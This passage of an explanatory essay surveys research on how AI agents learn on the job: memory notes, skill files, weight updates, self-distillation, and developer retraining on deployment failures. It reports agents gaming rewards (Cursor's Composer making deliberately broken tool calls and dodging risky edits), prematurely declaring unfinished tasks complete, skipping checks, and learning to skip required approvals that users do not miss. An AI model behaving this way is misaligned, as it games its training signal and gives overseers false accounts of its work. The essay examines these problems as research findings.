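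Short written lessons transferred better. With them, earlier practice on the simpler chores raised success at the cleaning chores from 65.5% to 72.0%. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that original records beat lessons, because records were much more useful than lessons when the agent had practised only one kind of chore, but lost that advantage when it had practised two. A bank with very varied requests might therefore do better with lessons, though Hu and colleagues ran each condition only twice.

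New memories can also crowd out old ones. In another simulated world, an agent that stored each lesson separately had a 75.5% success rate on its first kind of task, compared with 70% without memory. After it learned a second, more repetitive kind, its success rate on the first fell to 65.5%. The old lessons were still stored, but searches now mostly returned the many near-identical new ones.

Rules also go out of date. If the bank changes its dispute procedure, the agent's note about the old one becomes wrong, however carefully the agent wrote it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, using simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions in which facts change and similar facts accumulate. Across 10 memory systems and six models, accuracy generally fell as the history grew. Agents had particular trouble with questions that depend on the sequence of changes, such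 as what a value was before the latest update. They did badly on these questions even with the full history in context, so better storage alone would not solve the problem.

Zhu and colleagues asked an agent the same questions under three conditions to find out what to repair. In the first, the agent searched its own memory. In the second, they gave it the right entries from that memory, and in the third, they gave it the original text. If the agent fails when it searches but succeeds when given the right entries, its search is at fault. If it succeeds only with the original text, its memory entries lost or distorted the fact. If it fails even with the original text, the model is misreading the text.

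Switching an agent to a new model can also cause failures. Zhu and colleagues found that when a new model took over maintaining a summary-style memory, it lost facts that the old model had kept, although memories that agents search were nearly unaffected. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model did worse with another model's notes than with no notes. A company that keeps its agent's notes when it upgrades the model should therefore retest them with the new model.

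### Details lost in summaries

Compaction, in which a harness replaces a long history with a summary, loses details, as Patel found with Claude Code. According to Tablan and colleagues, Zahn and Chana found that compaction removed 60% of facts and silently dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour. Losing a constraint is especially dangerous because an agent that forgets that refunds need approval has no reason to ask, whereas it will probably look up an account number it has forgotten.

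No summary can anticipate everything the agent will need, so an obvious remedy is to keep the original record as well. Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, which links each lesson to the record it came from and tells the agent to check that record if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed task. Across eight sets of tasks, the average success rate was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links added. The links also reduced regression from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some of the improvement may come from the instruction to check the record, which the agent with lessons alone did not receive.

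### Skill files that mislead

Some agents turn their experience into skill files, which are written procedures that the harness offers for later tasks. A bad skill file can do more damage than a bad fact because it directs a whole series of actions. In Zhang and colleagues' online-shopping test, one stored procedure encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and deleting only that procedure raised the success rate. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which automatically written skills introduced bugs, overrode users' instructions or relied on assumptions that did not hold in later tasks.

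The researchers' own system, KEEL, treats a skill as a set of separate claims and keeps a history of each. A new claim starts as provisional, or as a draft if the evidence is weak. Later successes can confirm it. If contrary evidence appears, KEEL hides the claim from the agent until a corrected version replaces it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 44.0% of 166 tasks in 20 series without skills, 53.6% with skills written in the benchmark's standard way, and 65.7% with KEEL. The cost per task rose from $0.19 without skills to $0.80 with KEEL.

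The same system lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from 37.3% to 28.9%. Haiku may have produced worse lessons from its experience, or may have been less able to use the extra material. KEEL also relies on a detailed automatic check of every task, which the bank would not have for most requests.

### Sessions that never reset

Most benchmarks reset the agent before every task, so they miss problems that build up over many tasks. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that Romain Froger and colleagues turned two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for software engineering, into sequences of tasks. The conversation, memory, files and results of earlier actions all carried over from one task to the next. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences.

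Froger and colleagues address this by training the model with reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks, so that it learns how an early action affects later tasks. According to Voss, who doesn't say by how much, this improved reliability and carried over to other kinds of task. If the method works, developers could do this training before release. It would teach the agent to handle the effects of its earlier actions, but nothing about a particular workplace.

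Other researchers have found benefits from not resetting. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five research agents with and without the state they had built up on earlier tasks. On average, all five reached good solutions sooner with that state, though the advantage varied a lot in size. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data analyses, a reset partway through helped on tasks where the agent was doing badly and hurt on tasks where it was doing well. Part of this pattern would appear by chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the same scores they then compared with the reset runs. They also found that agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early in it, which may leave less room for checking.

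### Faults of design or costs of learning

People have some of these problems too. Surgeons trained first in open surgery got worse results with keyhole surgery, much as Hu and colleagues' agent did worse at cleaning chores after practising simpler ones. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that external memory only moves the old conflict between keeping existing knowledge and learning new things. Any learner that applies old lessons to new cases will sometimes misapply them, but the amount of harm depends on the system's design. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) finds that memory size alone can't explain why agents fail to take up valid updates, and that the system's architecture and the relationships between memories both matter.

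People and agents can both learn the wrong lesson from poor feedback, and a clerk who has done so may teach it to a new colleague. Outdated rules are more of a problem for agents, because an agent may store a new rule and still retrieve the old one, whereas a clerk who hears about a change will usually stop using the old rule.

The damage from rewriting and summarising looks more like a fault of present designs. A computer can keep exact records of every past case, which no person can do, and agents did better when they had access to those records. But Zhang and colleagues concede that an agent eventually has to condense its records.

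The bank can also test a lesson before relying on it, which would be hard to do with a clerk. It could rerun old requests with and without the lesson, and reject the lesson if too many requests that used to go well now fail. If the lesson misfires on one fraud report in ten, rerunning 30 past fraud reports has about a 96% chance of revealing at least one misfire, but somebody has to think to include those reports in the test.

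## Updating the weights of a deployed model

If the bank trained a lesson into its agent's weights instead of storing it as a note, the harness would no longer have to find it, and the agent might also acquire skills that nobody can write down. But training on new material can make a model worse at what it already does well, and one workplace provides few examples to train on. Researchers have made progress on both problems since 2025, mostly with small models and short tasks.

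### What notes may fail to teach

Patel's saxophone analogy is about skills and the bank's rule about disputes is a fact, but some failures fall between the two. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes hundreds of runs by IBM's CUGA agent and one other agent, which rarely failed for lack of knowledge. They knew how an app's interface worked but kept mishandling results that came in several pages, or they knew the user had contacts but kept picking the wrong one. An agent that knows a rule and keeps breaking it may need practice more than a reminder. Written memory still helped somewhat, but compressing it into a checklist removed most of the benefit.

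*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a more theoretical reason to change the weights. Learning from the context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while training could form new ones. This argument resembles Byrnes's objection to relying on long contexts, and it matters only for jobs that need concepts the model lacks. Knowing which customers' stories to check, for example, takes experience but probably not a new concept.

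### Why one job is hard to train on

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. Changing the weights to reduce the error on one example also alters the model's output on other inputs. This does little lasting harm during the original training, because examples of every kind keep appearing and correct it. If the bank trains its agent only on disputes, nothing corrects the damage to how it handles card replacements. Developers can mix old examples in with the new ones (replay), but the stock of old examples grows with everything the model learns.

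The second difficulty is the number of examples needed. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel divides the size of Llama 3 70B's weights by the 15 trillion tokens of its training data and gets about 0.075 bits per token. The same model stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, which is 35 million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it measures storage space rather than useful knowledge, but it does suggest why a model learns so little from a single mention in training.

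The third is cost. A provider can serve many customers together on the same machines because they all use the same weights. Giving each customer separate weights would lose much of that efficiency. LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights that Mowshowitz proposed using, reduce the problem. Transformer compares the memory one adapter needs to that of a short phone video.

### Training only the weights that a fact uses

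If forgetting comes from shared weights, one remedy is to train only those that little else depends on. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried this with a model of 1.3 billion weights . They replaced part of one layer with a table of a million slots, of which the model consults only a few for each token. When new material arrives, the method counts how often the model uses each slot, and compares this with 1,000 batches of general text:

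$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{1000+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here c(i) is the number of times the new material uses slot i, and b(i) is the number of general batches that use it. If every general batch uses a slot, the logarithm is zero and the slot is never trained. If only nine do, the logarithm is about 4.6. The method trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves all other weights unchanged.

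The researchers trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it on a different set of questions to see what it had forgotten.

| What the training changed | Fall in score on the other questions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| A LoRA adapter | 71% |
| The selected memory slots | 11% |

The model with memory slots learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. Part of the difference in forgetting arose because each method used the training algorithm that suited it best, but Lin and colleagues found that the model with memory slots also forgot less when all three used the same algorithm. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such slots to already trained models and also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting.

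These results make weight updates look much safer than they used to, but they don't show that updates work better than notes, because a note can also hold a trivia fact.

### A model that teaches itself

Self-distillation is more relevant to skills. It runs the same model in two roles. The "student" sees only the request, while the "teacher" also has something useful in its context, such as a demonstration or feedback on a failed attempt. Training makes the student behave more like the teacher, so that eventually the model acts as if it had the extra material when it doesn't. The loss is

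$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where x is the request, y is the student's own attempt, y with the subscript <t is the part of it before token t, and f is the extra material. Each π is a set of probabilities for the next token, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q, by adding up p × log(p/q) over the possible tokens. It is zero when they agree.

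Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give an example in which a user asks the model Qwen3-8B for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. One update might go as follows, with invented probabilities:

1. The model writes a function that counts up to and including n. At one point it could either write "+ 1", which includes n, or close the bracket, which leaves n out. It gave these options probabilities of 90% and 10%.
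2. The user replies, "Don't include n."
3. The same model now goes through its own attempt again with this reply in its context. At that point it gives the two options 20% and 80%. Elsewhere its probabilities barely change.
4. The divergence at that point is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Elsewhere it is close to zero.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the divergence. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the two scores behind these probabilities, the chance of writing "+ 1" without the feedback would fall from 90% to about 83%. Further steps would bring it closer to 20%.

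The bank could do the same with a failed conversation. Given feedback that the pending dispute blocked the higher limit, the teacher should assign a low probability to filing the dispute first, and nobody has to write out the correct actions. In practice, researchers use variants of this loss and a teacher that changes slowly to make training more stable.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations as the extra material. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on science questions, then tool use, then medical questions. The model kept each skill as it learned the next with self-distillation, whereas its performance on each skill dropped once it moved on with ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates the demonstrations directly. They argue that self-distillation causes little forgetting because the student trains on its own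 attempts and the teacher's behaviour is already close to the student's. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long.

It also made the model more likely to solve a task at least once in up to 128 attempts. The reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, by contrast, mostly made a model more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes do. So training can apparently add abilities as well as make existing ones more reliable.

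Training compares less favourably with external memory for learning facts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on natural disasters that happened after its original training data ended. With their method, it got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model scored 91% without this extra training when it had the right article in its context. That comparison assumes the search always finds the right article, so training might still do better where searches often fail.

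Hübotter and colleagues trained models on feedback such as error messages instead of demonstrations. On 131 competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%. A standard reinforcement learning method, which learns only from a score for each attempt, reached 41.2%, a level the feedback method reached with a quarter as many attempts. The model's average on other tests fell slightly, from 43.5 to 42.4. The model seems to have been tested on the same problems it practiced on, although the final test checked its programs more strictly. The advantage over the standard method nearly disappeared with the smallest models, which are worse at interpreting the feedback.

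In long tasks, much of what an agent does after a mistake depends on that mistake, so the teacher's feedback on the later steps is of little use. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) instead gives the teacher separate extra information at each turn of a conversation, so that the agent can learn from a failed run.

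### Training while reading

Another approach trains the model on its context while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model attend only to the most recent 8,000 tokens or so and compress everything earlier into its weights. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, the model updates its weights by

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

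where ℓ is the average error in predicting each token of the batch, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The updates change only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, each of which has a fixed counterpart to protect older knowledge. The original training simulates such updates on each training text, so that it produces starting weights that work well after them.

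With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, this model predicted text slightly better than one that attends to the whole context, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it recalled details poorly. When the researchers hid a short code in a text of that length, it found the code 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model that attends to everything. An agent built this way might get a good general sense of the bank's customers but forget which account it had frozen that morning, so it would still need notes. The updates also last for only one text, so someone would have to save the new weights before this counted as on-the-job learning.

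Google's experimental Hope model has parts that update at different speeds, so that fast parts can absorb new information while slow ones preserve what the model learned earlier. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models learned one rare language and then another from text in their context. An ordinary model lost the first language after learning the second, while a model with three update speeds almost fully retained it. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less, and that people still have to prepare its training data.

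### Training material that the model writes

An agent that learns on the job would have to prepare that data itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to do this. In an inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of statements that follow from it, and trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In an outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the lists that led to the most correct answers, so the model learns to write better training material.

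| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so the bank should not expect much from training its agent on raw transcripts. The agent would probably need to turn a failed dispute into many examples, with different cards, customers and wordings.

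Zweiger and colleagues did not solve forgetting. As the model learned new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined. The method is also slow, because testing a single list takes 30 to 45 seconds. It needs questions with known answers for every passage, and the bank would have to supply something similar for every lesson.

### Learning in service

Most of these experiments let the model practise the same material repeatedly before anyone tests it. At work, an agent gets one attempt at each request and can't rewind the customer. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service"), tried to reproduce these conditions with Qwen3-8B. The agent had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, and this attacker adapted as the agent improved. The system works in a loop:

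1. The agent handles a conversation once, and a checker scores whether it kept to the rules.
2. The system stores the conversation and the score.
3. A separate process keeps training a LoRA adapter on random samples of stored conversations.
4. The live agent switches to the new adapter without stopping. After a certain number of updates, the system discards old conversations.

Step 3 gets more out of each conversation by using it many times. But reusing conversations for too long made training unstable, because they came from an earlier version of the model.

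| Method | Rules kept, after all 100 scenarios | Rules kept, in scenarios not yet met | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Earlier examples in the context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

Self-distillation removed about two thirds of the failures after only 100 scenarios, and it also helped in scenarios the agent had not yet seen. This is the best evidence here that an agent can learn on the job by updating its weights.

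The improvement may not carry over to much of the bank's work. Most of it could come from one broad lesson, to follow the rules whatever the user says, but the bank has many separate rules that each need their own lesson. The comparison with memory is also weak. Examples in the context left the agent slightly worse off than no learning at all, so a better memory system or a stronger model might have done much better. The figures for forgetting cover only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so they don't show whether the agent lost unrelated abilities.

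*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) tested an agent on longer tasks, from a collection of text adventure games. The agent played each of six games four times, trained on the experience, and started again with an empty context. After five cycles, or 20 attempts per game, its average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0. Since each cycle began with an empty context, the improvement must have come from the updated weights. But the agent kept playing the same six games, which is easier than serving new customers.

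*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning in the context with learning in the weights under the same conditions. Retained experience saved agents from exploring the same things again, but it could lead them to skip checks the current task required. Reinforcement learning seemed to improve how agents used their experience, which suggests that the two kinds of learning work best together. For example, a bank might keep its rules in notes and train the agent to look them up and follow them.

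### Whether one workplace supplies enough examples

Self-distillation is the best reply to Patel's objection that one workplace can't supply the many examples that training needs, and Patel himself takes it seriously. The model first learns from a correction in its context, where it needs few examples, and training then transfers the result to the weights. Each attempt also provides more information, because self-distillation compares the student with the teacher at every token, while reinforcement learning typically gets one score for the whole attempt. But the model learns nothing from most tokens, so the gain is smaller than a comparison at every token suggests. In the programming example, almost all the information was in the choice between "+ 1" and a bracket.

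The results from 100 conversations and from 20 attempts per game suggest that this reply is at least partly right. A bank that handles 1,000 requests a day could supply that much practice on common requests within hours. But a type of request that makes up one in 10,000 would take about 200 days to come up 20 times, and the reliability tail probably contains many such types. The agent would have to learn to handle these from one or two cases, or from variations that it writes itself.

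Self-distillation also depends on what the model can work out from its context. If no amount of feedback helps the model tell a macrophage from a dot that looks like one, the teacher has nothing to pass on. This limits the method's value for the skills that notes can't convey, which were the main reason to change the weights. The limit is partial, because the student can become better than its first teacher. Before training, Hübotter and colleagues' model solved 42.5% of the programming problems with help from feedback and its own earlier solutions. After training, it solved 48.3% without any help. But this improvement took many attempts at problems whose solutions a computer could check.

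### Dreaming

Patel suggests, more speculatively, that an agent could make up for the shortage of examples by dreaming. It would build a simulation of its workplace, rehearse there, and update its weights with whatever worked. He cites as a precedent EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games and would probably beat a person if each had two hours with an unfamiliar game. For each step it takes in the real game, it takes dozens in simulation, so it gets far more practice from the same experience.

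Anthropic offers a feature called "dreaming" that, according to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, consolidates the memory of its managed agents. This feature is a form of external memory, whereas Patel uses the word to mean a change to the weights.

A workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. Shi and colleagues showed that people can build a simulated bank, but an agent that builds its own can include only the rules it knows. If it wrongly believes that the bank accepts a limit increase during a dispute, its simulated bank will too, and the agent will practise the mistake. Dreaming might therefore be better for reducing slips on familiar procedures than for supplying missing knowledge. Patel cites no experiment on dreaming with language models at work.

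### What the experiments leave unmeasured

The studies use different models and scales, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods, but the studies show what kinds of task researchers have tested.

| Study | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Questions about new facts | 0% | 89% |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming problems | 27.9% | 48.8% |
| Zweiger and colleagues | Questions about a passage | 32.7% | 47.0% |
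| Fallah and colleagues | Keeping to rules in a conversation | 27.2% | 75.2% |
| *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* | Text adventure games | 7.1 | 47.0 |

The last two results are the most relevant to reliability because they involve a series of actions or replies, while in the first three the model gives a single answer. But none of the five measures how often an agent repeats a particular failure in ordinary multi-step work, and none starts from an agent that already succeeds nine times in ten. Forgetting is a more serious problem at that level. Losing one percentage point on everything else matters little for a model that improves from 28% to 49%, but it could cancel the benefit for an agent that has only a few failures left to fix.

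A direct test would repeat Tablan and colleagues' experiment at the simulated bank, with one agent that stores each correction as a note and another that trains on it. If the second agent repeated fewer failures and did no worse on tasks it could already do, the case for changing the weights would be much stronger.

### Control over what the agent has learned

Most commercial uses of weight updates are narrower than learning on the job. Cursor's autocomplete model learns continuously, but it learns only one skill, which is the same for all users. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, but they have to choose the examples and start the training themselves. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that companies will eventually pay for weights that keep learning from their internal documents and messages, because even an expensive service could cost less than a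 senior engineer.

Such a company would have less control over individual lessons than it has with notes. If the bank's agent has a bad note about disputes, an employee can read it and delete it, but a bad lesson in the weights has no obvious location. The bank could go back to an earlier version of the adapter, but the agent would lose everything it had learned since. Customers might also teach the agent things the bank doesn't want it to know, especially if nobody reviews the feedback.

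Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that has kept learning since it was tested, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out in remarks that Transformer reported. The bank would need to rerun a set of old requests before each new adapter went live, as it might before accepting a new note. A note about disputes should mostly affect requests that involve disputes, but an update to the weights can affect any request, so the test would have to cover all of the agent's work.

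## Retraining on failures found in deployment

The bank could also leave the learning to the company that develops its agent's model. The developer would collect failures from many customers, retrain the model on them and release the improved version to everyone. Kokotajlo expected developers to do this every week and eventually every day, and the maker of one coding agent already does it several times a day. The bank's agent would learn nothing between releases, but retraining could still eliminate its repeated failures if the developer found out about them.

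### From a failed conversation to a tested repair

Soheil Feizi is a computer scientist whose company, RELAI, sells software for improving agents in this way. Feizi (2026), in *Continual Learning for AI Agents*, described the process in a talk. If the bank's agent files a dispute before asking for a higher credit limit, it would go roughly like this:

1. Detect. Software or a human expert reads the log of the conversation and notes what went wrong.
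2. Replay. The developer builds a simulation in which the same failure can happen again. It needs a mock version of the bank's systems, a simulated customer who wants both things, and a grader that checks the result.
3. Repair. The developer looks for the cause and makes the smallest lasting change that removes it.
4. Test against earlier successes. The changed agent runs through the new simulation and all the older ones.
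5. Ship. People review the proposed update and release it.

A log records only one event, so without replaying the failure in a simulation, the developer can't tell whether a sensible-looking change would have prevented it. But Feizi acknowledges that a plausible simulation may still be wrong. It could then reward mistakes, as could the simulations that an agent might build for itself.

A failure can be fixed without retraining the model. Feizi describes a support agent that cites an outdated policy and skips a required escalation. The right fix might be to correct a fact in its memory, clarify its instructions, make a tool return the current policy, block refunds until someone has escalated the case, or train the model to reason better. The bank could make most of these changes itself.

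Feizi states the test against earlier successes as a constraint on the repair:

$$\max_{A'} \; S(A', E_{K+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(A', E_i) \ge S(A, E_i) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, K$$

A is the current agent, A′ is the changed one, and S is an agent's score in a simulation. E₁ to E_K are the simulations built so far, and E_{K+1} is the new one. The changed agent should score as high as possible in the simulation of the new failure without scoring lower in any of the old ones.

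This rule is hard to satisfy because each score is estimated from a limited number of runs. Suppose a harmless update has a 20% chance of looking slightly worse in any one simulation. It would pass all of ten simulations about 11% of the time, and would almost never pass all of a hundred. The developer therefore has to tolerate small drops in score, and some of these will reflect real declines in performance. Milletarì and Kundu's retrained model did worse on 126 tasks although its average rose. If those tasks had been the earlier simulations, a strict version of the rule would have rejected the update.

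The cost also grows with every failure the developer adds. Feizi wants a method whose cost grows more slowly than the number of simulations, but doesn't supply one. In his main result, one round of optimisation raised a fictional support agent's score from 87% to 97% in a simulation with a rude caller. The seller ran this demonstration and apparently scored it on the same simulation that guided the changes, so it is weak evidence of how well the process works on real failures.

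### Cursor's training on live use

The code-editor company Cursor has the best-documented working case. Its approach skips the replay step and trains directly on how users respond.

Cursor began with Tab, its autocomplete model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, then making a suggestion earns on average

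$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The calculation behind each update needs data from the version being trained, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Given the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, it would have about 0.79 × 1.28 × 100 = 101 accepted for every 100 before. So the model hardly became more helpful in total, but it learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. A bank's agent could benefit similarly if it learned to hand over to a person the requests it would probably get wrong.

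Cursor now does the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. One of the tests, CursorBench, is built from real requests by Cursor's own engineers and researchers, along with hand-picked solutions, so it may miss a regression that affects only customers who work differently.

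In a comparison on live users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%, and cut response times by 10.3%. These improvements are small. Another 22 reductions of 3.13% each would halve dissatisfied replies, but nobody has shown that improvement would continue at that rate.

Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally threw out examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards.

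This case counts against Patel's complaint that developers learn almost nothing from running models for users. But this kind of retraining requires a large number of users, since Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches, and it requires access to the model's weights. Cursor built Composer 2.5 and its predecessor on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company whose agent runs on a closed model can usually only report failures to the model's developer and wait for a fix.

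### Failures get harder to find as they get rarer

Every step after detection depends on identifying the failures, which gets harder as the agent improves. Suppose a detector judges 95% of failures and 95% of successes correctly, and the bank's agent handles 1,000 requests a day.

| | Agent fails at 20% of requests | Agent fails at 2% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 20 |
| Failures the detector flags | 190 | 19 |
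| Successes the detector flags | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flagged requests that are failures | 83% | 28% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but the better agent produces far fewer failures to find and slightly more successes to misjudge. The share of flags that are real failures falls to half when the agent's failure rate equals the detector's error rate, which is 5% here. To keep that share at 83% for the better agent, the detector would have to flag only 0.4% of successes instead of 5%.

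How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged conversations. If an expert reads them all, the detector is still very useful, because it cuts the reading from 1,000 conversations to 68 and misses only one of the 20 failures. If software turns them straight into training examples, about seven in ten will train the agent to avoid something it did correctly.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate some of these errors, but it needs more data to do so. The errors average out over many jobs if they are unrelated to what the agent did. Measuring the agent's failure rate to a given precision takes about 1.4 times as many jobs with this detector as with a perfect one when the agent fails at 20% of jobs, and 4 times as many when it fails at 2%.

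But a detector's errors are often systematic. Suppose it always catches the same 190 of the 200 failures and misses the other 10 because they look like successes. If retraining removes all 190, the agent will fail at only 1% of requests, but the detector will catch none of those failures, and every request it flags will be a false alarm. The developer might conclude that the agent is now nearly perfect and that the detector needs to be less sensitive.

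### Whether agents know that they have failed

Failures would take the least effort to detect if the agent reported them itself. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested a similar idea by telling agents in a customer-service benchmark to end every message to the customer with a tag for the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. It compared each tag with the actual state of the simulated systems.

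Most models were reliable at some stages and not at others. GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4.1 were right at least 87% of the time once a task was complete, but no more than 12% of the time when it was partly done. They mostly erred by understating their progress. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, was right every time partway through but recognised only 48% of completed tasks as complete. Its partway result was measured after the researchers removed some formatting that their software couldn't read.

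If the bank treated every "not completed" report as a possible failure, an agent with Astra's record would flag about half of its successes. With a 2% failure rate, fewer than 4% of the flagged requests would be failures, even if the agent flagged every failure. This estimate is too pessimistic for reports made at the end of a conversation. Some of Astra's reports came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, and an agent that hands a customer to a person may reasonably report the request as not completed.

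The more dangerous mistake is declaring an unfinished task complete. In one run, a customer needed an internet connection of at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent measured 27.5 and ended the task anyway. Among the five models that did worst partway through tasks, 10–18% of the wrong reports at that stage were premature claims of completion. Simple remedies, such as reminders or telling the model which stage it had reached, didn't generally solve the problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that software should not rely on the model's reports alone to decide when a task is finished.

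The study measures whether agents judge their progress correctly, not whether they detect their mistakes. An agent could correctly report that it had finished without detecting that it had cancelled the wrong card. But agents that often misjudge their progress are probably unreliable at detecting their mistakes too, so the study supports Greenblatt's view that models are poor at assessing their own work.

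### Lucky successes and mistakes that users approve

Even a correct result can be a bad example to train on. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which a coding agent had fixed a real bug and passed the tests. It scored each run by comparing it with other successful runs on the same task, and by whether the agent explored, edited and checked its work in a sensible order. It classed 10.7% of the runs as "lucky" because the agent had blindly retried failed steps, undone its own progress or skipped checks. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

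Developers often train models to imitate any run that passed, which would also teach them the habits behind lucky passes. An agent that succeeded by trial and error may also fail next time, especially at a bank, where it can't retry a payment until one goes through. A lucky pass still produced a correct fix, though, and which passes count as lucky is partly a matter of choice.

Checking how the agent worked might also give the developer more to learn from when failures are scarce. If 10.7% of the bank agent's successes were lucky, it would have about 105 near misses a day in addition to its 20 failures. The true share would probably be lower, because the bank agent is more reliable than the agents in the study, which passed only about 63% of their attempts.

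Users who are satisfied with wrong work are a harder problem. The traveller in Kundu and Milletarì's hotel test had no reason to complain about the missing approval. If 95% of customers are happy when the agent skips the approval and only 80% are happy when it makes them wait, training on satisfaction will teach the agent to skip it. A central developer would then spread this behaviour to every hotel that uses the agent.

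Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training than in simulations, because real users want their tasks done and will object if they aren't. They add that the reward has to capture what users really want. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing was easy to notice because the number of edits dropped. But an edit that introduces a subtle bug counts as one the user kept, even if the bug stays in the code for months. Expert review or a check of the underlying records could catch some of these cases, but user feedback alone can't.

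### Feedback that arrives late

Cursor usually hears from users within an hour of suggesting an edit. It expects feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents work alone for longer, because users will return only every few hours and will judge a complete result.

A bank customer might not notice a mistake until the next monthly statement. By then, a developer that released a new version every five hours could have released 144 more. The complaint would be about a version that had long been replaced. Jackson and colleagues say that training on data from older versions is harder and makes the model more likely to overdo what it learns. A developer could release less often, but then every fix would take longer.

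Replayable tests avoid much of this difficulty, because once the developer has turned the complaint into a simulation, they can run the current model in it and see whether the failure still happens. Cursor's method therefore seems better suited to frequent failures that users notice at once, and Feizi's to rare ones that take longer to notice.

### What one release can fix for everyone

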